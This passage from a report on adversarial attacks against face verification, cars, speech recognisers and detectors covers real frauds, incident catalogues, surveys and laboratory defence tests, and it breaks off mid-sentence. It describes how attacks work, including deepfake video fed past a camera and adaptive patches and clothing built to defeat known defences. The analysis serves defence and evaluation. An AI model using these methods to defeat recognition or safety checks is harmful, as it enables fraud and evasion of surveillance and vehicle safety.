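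Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with a wall of his own and Full Self-Driving switched on.

| Driver | Car | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y | Autopilot | Drove through the wall |
| Paul | Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer | Full Self-Driving | Did not stop by itself, so Paul braked |
| Paul | Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 computer | Full Self-Driving, newer version | Stopped by itself |

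Paul's Model Y test weakens the objection that Rober had merely chosen the wrong function, since the more capable function failed too. The Cybertruck test shows that a Tesla without lidar could detect such a wall. It is harder to tell why the Cybertruck succeeded where the Model Y failed, because the two vehicles also differed in their computers, cameras and software versions. Tesla has updated its software many times since, so none of the three results describes a car with current software.

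Both men had reasons to want a dramatic video, and Luminar, which supplied Rober's lidar car, sells the sensor that performed better. Neither test measures how often a Tesla would hit a painted wall. A few runs at a blank wall of the same size would have made the tests more informative, because a car that fails to brake for a blank wall has a problem unrelated to the painting.

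## Incident records, practitioner surveys and feasibility assessments

Criminals, protesters and advertisers have also interfered with recognition products in everyday use. Attackers can compute an optimised adversarial example, as most of the researchers did, or use a simple trick that needs no computation. They can also bypass the sensor and feed the system false data.

### The Shanghai tax fraud

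In 2018, two people in China began using strangers' identities in the Shanghai tax office's system, which checked users by face recognition. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) puts the proceeds at $77 million, far more than in any other face recognition case in the catalogue. The pair bought personal details and high-resolution face photographs on an online black market and registered accounts in the victims' names. For the face check, they submitted a software-generated video based on a victim's photograph, with added movements such as blinking. They then used a shell company to send invoices to supposed clients.

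The fraudsters' video never passed through a camera, so a better camera would not have stopped them. An identity-checking app normally receives its picture from the phone's operating system, and someone who controls the phone can replace the camera image with a video. The matching model then compares two images of the victim's face, so the similarity is high. Yang and colleagues had to compute their masks because each attacker started with the wrong face. The fraudsters' video already showed the victim's face, so they only had to mislead the liveness check, which they did by imitating a live person rather than searching for a weak spot in the model.

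MITRE (2023) nevertheless calls the case an "adversarial attack" in a fact sheet, and AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it as an "Adversarial Example". These labels are defensible under a broad definition, because the pair did build an input that made a model give a wrong output. But MITRE's list of the steps in the fraud does not include the technique it calls "Craft Adversarial Data". Anyone who counts incidents by their labels would attribute a tax authority's $77 million loss to adversarial examples.

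The sum is uncertain. The fact sheet gives over $77 million as the losses, while the case record gives it as the amount the two people collected, and neither shows the calculation. The face value of false invoices can be much higher than what the fraudsters keep or the state loses.

### Wigs and deepfakes

Another fraud in the catalogue used even less technology. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. The state verified claimants through the company ID.me, which compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The man obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with pictures of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie.

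The face matcher made a correct match every time it accepted him, because both pictures showed the same man. The document check failed by accepting the licences. ID.me and the state's employment department eventually noticed the fraud, and in May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

Criminals can now buy the tools for a fraud like the one in Shanghai. In October 2024, researchers at the security company Cato Networks described ProKYC, a tool whose sellers offer fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE classes this as an incident but names no defrauded exchange and no loss in its summary, so the case is stronger evidence that such tools are sold than that they have been used successfully. The catalogue also includes a 2024 exercise in which testers from iProov, a company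 that sells face verification, got past a mobile identity check by feeding it face-swapped pictures, which shows that at least one service was still vulnerable to this method six years after the tax fraud began.

### Television commands and traffic cones

The two best-known voice incidents date from 2017. In January, a San Diego television station reported on a six-year-old girl in Texas who had ordered a doll's house through her family's Amazon Echo. A presenter repeated the girl's request on air, and viewers told the station that their Echos had then tried to order doll's houses. Nobody knows how many devices reacted, because the evidence consists of viewers' complaints.

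In April, Burger King did this deliberately with a short television advertisement. An actor asked Google's assistant what the Whopper burger was, and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article on it. Within hours, Google stopped its devices from responding to the advertisement.

In both cases the assistants transcribed normal, audible speech correctly but did not check whether the speaker was in the room. The advertisement also avoided the main weakness of the hidden commands in the laboratory experiments, which seldom worked from more than a metre or two away. Recognisers handle ordinary speech across a living room, and a broadcast reaches many living rooms at once. Everyone could hear the command, which suited Burger King but would be a drawback for a burglar.

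In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis in San Francisco to protest against the expansion of the operators, Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cones.

This worked without the car misrecognising anything. The cone really was on the bonnet, and there was no driver to remove it. Stopping was the cautious response, much as slowing down was for the Tesla that encountered a projected pedestrian. The activists used a cheap cone to achieve on real robotaxis what Wong and colleagues' computed stopping patch achieved in simulation.

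| Incident | What the system received | What went wrong | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax fraud, from 2018 | A fake video in place of the camera image | The liveness check accepted it | Bypass of the sensor |
| Unemployment fraud, 2020 to 2021 | A real face in a wig and a forged licence | The document check accepted the licence | Simple trick |
| Television report, 2017 | A presenter's audible words | The assistant obeyed a broadcast | Accident, with no attacker |
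| Burger King advertisement, 2017 | An actor's audible question | The assistant obeyed a broadcast | Simple trick |
| Robotaxi protests, 2023 | A real cone on the bonnet | The car could not resume its journey | Simple trick |

### What the incident databases contain

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 68 case studies, of which MITRE classes 50 as exercises and 18 as incidents. None of the 18 incidents involves an optimised pattern or sound used against face recognition, a car or a speech recogniser. Only one exercise, MITRE's own test of a commercial face identification service, used a printed, optimised pattern in a physical attack. The team trained a surrogate model on open data and optimised the pattern by expectation over transformation.

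The catalogue also rates the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. The catalogue rates white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer attacks as "Demonstrated". It rates manual modification, in which the attacker changes the input by hand through trial and error, as "Realized".

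For cars and speech, however, the lack of incidents in the catalogue is only weak evidence that none have happened. None of its 68 case studies deals with either kind of system, even as an exercise, although researchers have published the Tesla lane attack and many attacks on voice assistants. Since the catalogue omits these well-known experiments, it could easily omit an obscure crime too. Its contributors have also turned to newer problems, with eight of the 18 incidents concerning large language models or the software agents built on them.

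The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, draws largely on press reports. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics. When they presented the work in February 2023, they said they had looked through the database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. Their search does not cover incidents added since. The plate patterns and camera-defeating clothing that made the news in 2025 and 2026 were demonstrations by people who wanted publicity.

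### How many attacks could go unrecorded

An attack appears in a public database only if the victim notices it and recognises it as an attack. The company must then disclose it, or someone else must find out, and a journalist or researcher must write about it in enough detail for an editor to classify it. *Position* (2024), a proposal for better reporting of AI security incidents, says that people often know the weaknesses of AI models well without knowing whether anyone exploits them in practice.

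Let *q* be the chance that an attack passes all these filters. If *N* independent attacks have taken place, the chance that none of them appears in a database is (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The largest *N* that still leaves a 5% chance of an empty record is

$$N_{\max}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

where the approximation holds for small *q*. If half of all attacks reached a database, an empty record would make more than four attacks unlikely. Now suppose instead that victims notice 30% of attacks, companies disclose 30% of those, and databases pick up 30% of the disclosures. Then *q* is 2.7%, and about 110 attacks could have taken place without leaving a single entry. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

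The chance that an attack is discovered also depends on the attacker's aim. An impersonator who steals money leaves a victim with a reason to complain and payments that investigators can trace, though the Californian fraud still lasted 14 months. Someone who evades a watchlist camera triggers no alert, and an investigator looking into a car that ran a stop sign would probably suspect the driver before checking the sign for stickers. The lack of recorded optimised attacks is therefore better evidence of their actual absence in fraud than in surveillance or driving.

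### What practitioners fear and prepare for

Surveys can reach companies that never publish their incidents. The most widely cited is by Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020), who questioned 28 companies in 11 industries. According to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), only six of them were ready to assign staff to building models that resist adversarial attacks. The 2023 paper adds that even a company that takes the threat seriously might hesitate, because such models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, whether or not an attack ever comes.

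In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about how their organisations use AI, including who can access their models and where their data come from. They compared the answers with what researchers assume about the six most studied kinds of attack. Each set of assumptions fitted some real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders seldom have. Most of the teams that attacked cars likewise could not see the target's scores.

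Neither survey measures how often attacks happen. A company may not hire staff because it has seen no attacks, because it would not recognise one or because it has more urgent problems. The samples cover many industries, so they reveal little about makers of cameras, cars and voice assistants. Both surveys also predate the recent spread of AI agents.

A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues private data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. The researchers found that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They studied 100 of the evasive pages more closely and found tricks known for decades rather than signs of gradient calculations.

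Some of the phishers had altered company logos by hand. According to MITRE's record of the case, this fooled the model that looks for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. Many of the sign attacks on cars likewise fooled a model but failed against the full system.

However, the sample contains only pages that went to human review because the detector was uncertain about them. It would therefore miss a well-optimised attack, which would make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that optimised ones are absent. In their slides, the researchers asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

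They also questioned how researchers measure the resources an attack requires. A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector ranked teams by how few queries they used. The winning team needed 320 but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might have preferred the faster team's method. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. The same objection applies to the query counts used to compare speech attacks.

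### RAND's feasibility assessment

In the 2022 RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether an adversary could use such attacks in a military conflict. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from American surveillance, and concluded that adversarial attacks of this kind are "possible in theory but infeasible in most cases" and that cheaper and more effective methods often exist.

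Their first experiment seems to suggest the opposite. They trained a small image classifier with 73% accuracy. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 8%, and an attack by someone who knew neither its design nor its training data reduced it to 18%. Not knowing the model therefore weakened the attack by only ten percentage points. But this was a digital attack on tiny images, and the surrogate model resembled the target in ways that a surrogate for a closed product might not.

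In the second experiment, the team attached printed patterns to a Jeep, or laid them along its route, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They knew the three detectors' internals, which favored the attacker. The patterns reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests. In the drone footage, they disrupted detection at some heights but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a pattern visible from realistic surveillance distances might have to be as large as a football field.

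Even a nearly perfect pattern would not hide a moving vehicle for long. If the attack works in 99% of frames and the video has 30 frames per second, the detector finds the vehicle on average once every

$$\frac{1}{30\times 0.01}\approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}$$

which is often enough for software to reconstruct its path. As with the cars that remember signs, the gaps would be longer if the detections came in clusters.

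For speech, the team compared a computed disturbance with three crude manipulations, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers played to an open speaker identification model.

| Manipulation | Average accuracy of speaker identification |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed disturbance | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Slightly reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three crude methods beat the computed disturbance. The comparison is not quite fair, since the disturbance was an existing white-box attack designed to corrupt transcripts, not to disguise speakers. It was also much harder than the crude manipulations to distinguish from normal recordings using a simple statistical analysis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that newer black-box attacks on speaker recognition worked over the air and might be approaching practical use.

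They recommended combining several kinds of sensor, because a printed pattern does not fool a radar. But they warned that the combination can fail too, citing the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 in Arizona. The test car had lidar, radar and a camera, and its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. With each change it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems had failed to recognise her, so a simple majority vote would have failed too. There was no attacker, but an attack that only made the classification keep changing might have had the same effect on that software.

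RAND's conclusion applies best to the situation it studied, in which the attacker wants to hide something from distant aircraft. RAND did not examine false detections, which are the easier kind of attack on a car that remembers signs. The distances it studied were also much longer than those at an entrance gate, where Ma and colleagues' cheek patches worked from less than a metre away.

### Cheap methods or poor detection

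Crimes that use optimised attacks may be missing from the records because criminals have easier methods that work, or because nobody has noticed the attacks.

The frauds support the first explanation. A stolen photograph or a wig was enough, and neither required a surrogate model. Evidence from email filters supports it too. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) records that researchers at the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails that had evaded filters, including AI-based ones. The attackers had a strong motive, and security companies can examine the messages that got through, but the technique they found was again simple: the senders had inserted hidden, harmless text. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier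 finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

The second explanation is more plausible for cameras and cars than for email. Operators rarely review footage in which the software found nothing, and a car may not keep images of a sign it missed. Someone trying to pass a single camera unrecognised also has more reason to prepare carefully than a phisher, who can use crude methods because he can send a million messages and needs only a few to get through.

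Operators could test the second explanation by attacking their own systems. A company could send people with known adversarial patterns past its cameras without telling the staff who review the footage, then count how many of these attacks the staff discover to estimate the first part of *q*. If staff found most of the planted attacks but never a real one, poor detection would no longer be a convincing explanation. Independent auditors could also examine random samples of stored footage and audio, including stretches that triggered no alert, because checking only alerts or uncertain cases would repeat the blind spot in the phishing study.

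If the first explanation is right and criminals don't compute patterns because easier methods work, then blocking those methods should push some of them towards optimised attacks. An identity service could require proof that each picture came from the phone's real camera, which would block the method used in Shanghai. Fraudsters might then turn to printed masks like those of Yang and colleagues, or sellers of tools like ProKYC might start offering them. But fraudsters might instead bribe an employee or steal a password, in which case optimised attacks would stay rare.

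## Laboratory tests of defences

Companies can prepare for optimised attacks before criminals use them. Researchers have tested many defences, nearly all of them on open models. Most of the camera tests measure how well a detector still finds people. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the detector finds almost everyone and rarely marks anything else as a person.

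### Attackers who know the defence

A weak defence can pass a test if the attacks in that test ignore it. Testers often take patches that somebody designed against an undefended detector, switch on the defence and count how many patches stop working. An attacker who knew about the defence would include it in the search, which makes the attack adaptive:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

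Here *g* is the processing that the defence adds, and the other symbols mean the same as in the general attack formula at the start. Some kinds of processing, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) explains that the attacker can then calculate gradients using a smooth approximation of that step and check the results on the real one.

Two studies tested some of the same defences on the open detector Faster R-CNN. One defence, LGS, smooths busy parts of the picture, while three others, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard, look for a patch and remove it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mainly used patches designed without regard to the defences. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used attacks designed against each defended detector.

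| Defence | Patches designed without the defence | Adaptive patches | Adaptive clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 | 2.2 |

The studies used different pictures and patches, so the fairest comparison is between each score and the top row of its column. LGS has an excellent score in the first column, but against adaptive patches the detector performed worse with LGS than with no defence. NAPGuard has the best score in the first column but only the third best in the second.

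An adaptive attack can also fail because the testers did not search well enough. Zheng and colleagues found that the masking defence PAD withstood their adaptive attack, which they attribute to PAD's use of a large segmentation model whose gradients are hard to exploit. An attacker with a better approximation of that model might still succeed.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. In symbols:

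$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change δ that most increases the loss for a training picture *x* with correct answer *y*. The outer part adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that loss, averaged over the training pictures.

During PBCAT training, the software puts a patch at a random place on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the loss is most sensitive. It also adds a faint disturbance to the whole picture. It repeatedly adjusts the patch and the disturbance to increase the detector's errors, and the detector's weights to reduce them. About half of the objects get no patch, so the detector also learns from ordinary ones.

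The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored 95.4 on unaltered pictures, compared with 96.2 after normal training. It scored 77.6 against adaptive patches, and 60.2 and 56.4 against two kinds of adaptive clothing that had reduced the normally trained detector's score to almost zero. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, ten hours more than an earlier form of adversarial training, but the finished detector needs no extra computation to run.

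The faint disturbance was essential. When Li and colleagues trained with patches alone, the detector scored no more than 1.6 against either kind of clothing. Learning to resist small, intense patches had not prepared it for a pattern spread over the body. The benefit also varied between detectors. After the full training, another detector, DN-DETR, scored 56.8 against one kind of clothing but only 16.8 against the other.

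The physical evidence is thin. Li and colleagues ran the detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing and report that it found them in most frames, without giving a rate. They argue that digital tests are sufficient because printed attacks are usually weaker than digital ones.

### Transforming the input

A computed adversarial pattern may stop working if the system first blurs, compresses or resamples the input, while a person or a spoken word remains recognisable. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and dampens the regions with the sharpest changes, because many computed patches are busier than their surroundings. It hardly reduces accuracy on unaltered images (95.9 in Li and colleagues' test).

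Attackers can respond to a smoothing filter by making a smoother patch. They also have a reason to do so when no filter is used, because distance and resizing mix neighbouring colours much as a blur does. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds patches from larger areas of uniform colour, which keep their structure when the picture shrinks. A patch designed to work from further away may also get past a smoothing filter, even if its designer never considered one.

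*De-AntiFake* (2025) describes filtering, compressing and smoothing audio as easy to use but ineffective. It reports better results for diffusion models, which rebuild a clean recording from a noisy one, though mainly for the recognition of short commands. A diffusion model also gives the attacker another target. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), 15 people who work with audio could understand attacked recordings reasonably well before a denoising model processed them, but not afterwards.

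Cleaning audio can also interfere with other protections. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that making speech easier to recognise can remove the subtle traces that reveal a synthetic voice. A product that needs both cleaning and fake-voice detection should probably run the detection on the original recording.

### Finding and masking a patch

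Masking defences look for the patch, cover it and pass the rest of the picture to the detector. Some use a second network trained on examples of patches. Others look for regions with unusual statistics, or use a generative model to find parts that do not fit an ordinary picture.

Zheng and colleagues compared patch defences using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Averaged over the detectors, the detection score was 30.7 without a defence, 76.5 with NutNet, 76.1 with PAD and 75.9 with NAPGuard. NutNet was also among the fastest, while PAD needed about 30 seconds per image. NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors better. Covering part of a patch may be enough to stop it working, and a mask that fits the patch exactly may still hide something the detector needs.

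The researchers also printed 30 patches and photographed them at distances of 3 to 9 metres. Defences that had worked on digital pictures generally also worked on these photographs, but PAD did much worse because it tended to mistake people for patches and mask them. All the defences were weakest when the patch faced the camera.

A network trained to find patches depends on having seen similar ones. SAC scored only 4.2 against one kind of patch, but 71.3 after retraining on the new collection, which did not contain that kind. The same retraining raised another method, Ad-YOLO, only from 18.3 to 22.4. Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog, were also hard to find, but they were less dangerous, since the undefended detectors still scored over 70 against them.

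### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, suspected that these defences worked mainly because the patches in the tests were small. They first tested FNC, which limits unusually strong responses inside the network and assumes no particular patch size. Against patches of the usual size, the Faster R-CNN detector scored more than 53 with FNC and 37.3 without it. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide and tall and designed to defeat FNC, the defence no longer made a significant difference. The detector with FNC still scored over 60 against patches of the same larger size that were designed without taking FNC into account, so a test using only those patches would have missed the failure.

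A pattern that covers the body causes several problems for defences. After a defence masks a small patch, the detector can still use the head, legs and outline, but masking a whole outfit removes most of the person. A large pattern can also spread its effect over many moderately unusual areas, none of which stands out enough for a filter to catch. A network that has learned to find compact patches on people may treat a patterned shirt and trousers as ordinary clothes.

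The researchers then optimised a texture for a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person. In simulation, the undefended detector scored 88.5 with a random texture and 0.03 with the optimised one. None of the nine defences kept the score above 6. Seven failed against the texture designed for the undefended detector, while defeating the other two, FNC and adversarial training, required adaptive textures. Tests on a second detector, FCOS, gave similar results, with no score above 6.8.

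Defences often remained partly effective against textures designed for other detectors. For example, the adversarially trained detector scored 62.7 against the texture designed for the undefended one. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimised a single texture against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC together. They had this texture and the earlier ones printed on fabric and made into clothes, then filmed two people wearing them and turning round about 4 metres from the camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector did not locate the person with at least 50% confidence.

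| Defence | Simulated score, joint outfit | Attack success rate, outfit for the undefended detector | Attack success rate, joint outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 11.1 | 5% | 65% |
| FNC (limits strong responses) | 3.7 | 95% | 98% |
| APE (finds and limits strong responses) | 0.4 | 92% | 95% |
| LGS (smoothing) | 1.2 | 28% | 83% |
| IDBD (suppresses busy regions) | 0.8 | 25% | 70% |
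| Jedi (masking) | 17.2 | 79% | 88% |
| SAC (masking) | 0.6 | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard (masking) | 0.6 | 96% | 96% |
| UDF (protective frame around the picture) | 1.7 | 73% | 81% |

The joint outfit beat seven defences that were not used in its design, so an attacker may not need to know which defence a system uses. Every outfit had exactly the same success rate against SAC and NAPGuard as against the undefended detector, which suggests that these two defences detected nothing to mask. The joint outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front, whatever the defence. It did worst from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

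The results are also evidence that digital tests are not sufficient. Jedi had the best score against the joint outfit in simulation but ranked fifth among the nine defences when people wore the outfit.

Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier adversarially trained detector, not PBCAT. The same method scored 30.5 and 39.6 against adaptive clothing in Li and colleagues' tests, but only 6.0 against Zhang and colleagues' texture, which did not have to look like camouflage. PBCAT's scores of 56 and 60 might also fall against this texture, but neither paper reports that test.

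The table probably overstates the danger for a surveillance operator. The attackers knew the detector, which outsiders seldom do. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 128 frames, which show only two people. A 65% success rate also means the detector still found the wearer in about a third of the frames. If frames were independent, it would miss the wearer in ten consecutive frames only 1.3% of the time (0.648<sup>10</sup>). Failures cluster by viewing angle, so the real chance is higher, particularly for someone walking straight towards the camera.

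### Certified masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's output, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The best-known certified defence against patches is PatchCleanser. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to pictures of German traffic signs.

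The software makes 36 copies of the picture and masks a different square in each. The squares overlap enough that any patch of the assumed size lies completely inside at least one of them. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 36 copies, the software accepts it. Otherwise, the software takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds a second mask, trying each of the 36 positions in turn. If the answer for one of these copies stays the same with every second mask, the software accepts that answer. If no minority answer does, it accepts the majority answer.

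Suppose the classifier reads an unaltered sign correctly under every possible pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One mask, M, covers the patch, so the copy with M looks the same as it would without the attack. The classifier reads this copy correctly, and still does whatever second mask the software adds. A wrong minority answer changes when the software adds M as the second mask, because M covers the patch, so the software rejects that answer. The software therefore returns the correct answer even if most of the first 36 answers are wrong. Checking that the classifier reads a picture correctly under every pair of masks takes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 runs.

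The proof covered only 4.8% of the signs when the network was trained normally. A mask over the centre can hide the digits, making speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues retrained the network on masked signs, which raised this certified accuracy to 60.0%. On unaltered signs, the retrained network with the defence was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a normal network without it. Digital patches lowered accuracy to 85.7% for the defended network and 76.6% for the normal one. Those patches were not adaptive, but the 60% certified accuracy holds against adaptive ones too. The proof gives no assurance either way for the other 40% of signs.

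The guarantee assumes a single square patch covering no more than 2.4% of the picture. It does not apply to two patches or a larger one. The defender could use bigger masks, but these would hide more of the sign. The method would need masks about as large as the wearer to defend against the adversarial clothes.

The certificate also applies to the unaltered picture, which a camera in use may never receive. If a sign already carries a patch, many pairs of masks leave the patch visible and produce wrong answers, so the software cannot confirm that the condition for the certificate holds. *MRCert* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified none of the attacked pictures in the paper's main tests, and proposes a method that can certify some of them.

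Speed is another difficulty. Even when all the first answers agree, PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times. At 30 frames per second, that is 1,080 runs a second for each sign in view, and the number can reach nearly 20,000. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round, in which six masks cover each possible patch position. It reports almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. For patches covering 2% of the picture, it reports 75.5% certified accuracy on the large image collection ImageNet, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

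The proof behind the 75.5% seems incomplete, however. If the answers differ, CertMask accepts an answer that appears exactly six times, or the majority answer if there is none. An error can occur if the six copies in which a mask covers the patch give the right answer, a seventh copy also does, and all the others agree on a wrong one. No answer then appears exactly six times, so CertMask accepts the wrong majority answer. The paper's four theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote gives the right answer. PatchCleanser's slower second round prevents this kind of error.

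Certified methods also exist for detectors. Zheng and colleagues tested two of them on Faster R-CNN against one older single-patch attack and measured scores of 70.6 and 71.5, compared with 86.1 for NutNet. An operator would have to choose between NutNet's better performance against known patches and the certified methods' guarantee for a narrow class of unknown ones.

### Checks over time and between sensors

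A single wrong frame matters less if the system compares it with others. A car could ignore any sign that stays in view for less than a second, which would have defeated the half-second stop sign in the advertisement. However, this would also delay its response to real signs, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second. Memory can help prevent the system from missing real signs, as spatial memorisation apparently does for hidden signs. Neither measure helps against an attack that works in every frame.

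Comparing sensors makes the attacker's job harder, because a sticker that fools the camera does nothing to a lidar. How much harder depends on how the car combines their readings. Suppose one attack fools the camera 80% of the time, another fools the lidar 30% of the time, and the two outcomes are independent. If the attacker has to fool both sensors at once, the combined attack succeeds 24% of the time.

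| Rule for accepting an object | A real object stays hidden | A false object gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 24% | 86% |
| Both sensors must agree | 86% | 24% |

If the car reacts to anything that either sensor detects, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an object (a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if the two attacks succeed independently), but only one to create a false object. If the car reacts only when both sensors detect something, fooling one is enough to hide an object, but creating a false one requires fooling both. A manufacturer worried about running people over will prefer the first rule and accept more false braking. The Tesla that slowed down for a projected pedestrian seems to have followed a rule of this kind.

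Many systems add up weighted scores from their sensors instead of using a strict rule. If the camera's score has most of the weight, fooling the camera may be enough to fool the system, in which case the second sensor adds cost but little protection.

The assumption that the sensors fail independently can also be wrong. A solid object with a misleading shape and surface could affect the camera and the lidar together, as Yang and colleagues' printed masks did with the sensors of phones and access gates. Fog and heavy rain can also impair both sensors, and an attacker can wait for bad weather. A useful test would therefore attack the sensors together and measure what the car does. Multiplying the success rates of separate attacks would make the combination look safer than it is.

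### Checking what the microphone heard

WaveGuard, a 2021 defence for speech recognition, transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after altering it. The alteration should barely change the transcript of normal speech, but it often disrupts the finely computed disturbance that an attacker has added, which changes the transcript. If the two texts differ by more than a set share of their characters, WaveGuard reports an attack.

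Hussain and colleagues tested five ways of altering audio to detect attacks, using 100 recordings and their attacked versions. The best method reduced each recording to the strength of its frequency bands over time and rebuilt the audio from that. It separated normal from attacked clips every time for three attacks that aimed to produce a chosen phrase, and 92% of the time for one that only garbled the transcript. Rebuilding the audio took about 0.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. The method also needs a second transcription, which can run alongside the first.

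The researchers then made the attack adaptive by requiring both transcriptions to contain the attacker's phrase. Detection accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, for filtering, rounding and resampling. The best alteration still achieved 95.5%, and fell to 50% only when the researchers allowed a disturbance with about 30 times the amplitude needed against an undefended system.

This defence protects well against an attacker who wants to remain inaudible. It may be much weaker against commands hidden in music, whose designers already accept a lot of noise. The louder disturbance peaked about 15 decibels below the speech, and the music attacks had signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 9 to 15 decibels. The two measures differ, but the loudness appears similar. The tests were also digital and used only one open recogniser.

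A voice assistant could instead check whether the sound came from a loudspeaker. This would block hidden commands and plain recordings alike, and would have stopped the television advertisement that set off Google Home. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, work that first appeared in 2022, use the ring of microphones in a smart speaker. The software compares the sound's strength at each frequency across the microphones:

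$$A(f)=\operatorname{std}\big(\log y_1(f),\,\ldots,\,\log y_N(f)\big)$$

Here *y*<sub>*k*</sub>(*f*) is the strength at frequency *f* in microphone *k*, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In a circular array, the spread depends only slightly on where the speaker stands, so it mostly reflects the source. A small neural network combines the spread with other features to distinguish a mouth from a loudspeaker.

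In a test with 20 people and 14 playback devices, the system wrongly accepted 13 of 22,539 recordings and wrongly rejected 40 of 10,241 genuine commands. The check took 0.12 seconds with six microphones on a desktop computer. But the network had been trained on the same people and devices. For people not in its training data, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 93.0% on average, and to 74.5% for one person. A network trained on data from a quiet room was 98.8% accurate with moderate background noise and 86.3% accurate with loud noise.

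*AuthGlass* (2025), which tests similar checks on smart glasses, suggests some near-perfect results come from learning the quirks of the test loudspeakers. Results for unfamiliar devices matter most, because an attacker can buy a loudspeaker the designers never tested. The paper's own method avoids training on attacks, but its accuracy fell to 76% when the attack came from the wearer's position.

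### The cost of everyday use

Most inputs are not attacks, so a defence has to earn its errors on ordinary ones. The defended traffic sign network misread 6.3% of unaltered signs, compared with 0.8% for the normal one. Let *a* be the share of signs that carry a patch. Using the accuracies that Saxena and colleagues measured, the defence reduces the total number of errors only if

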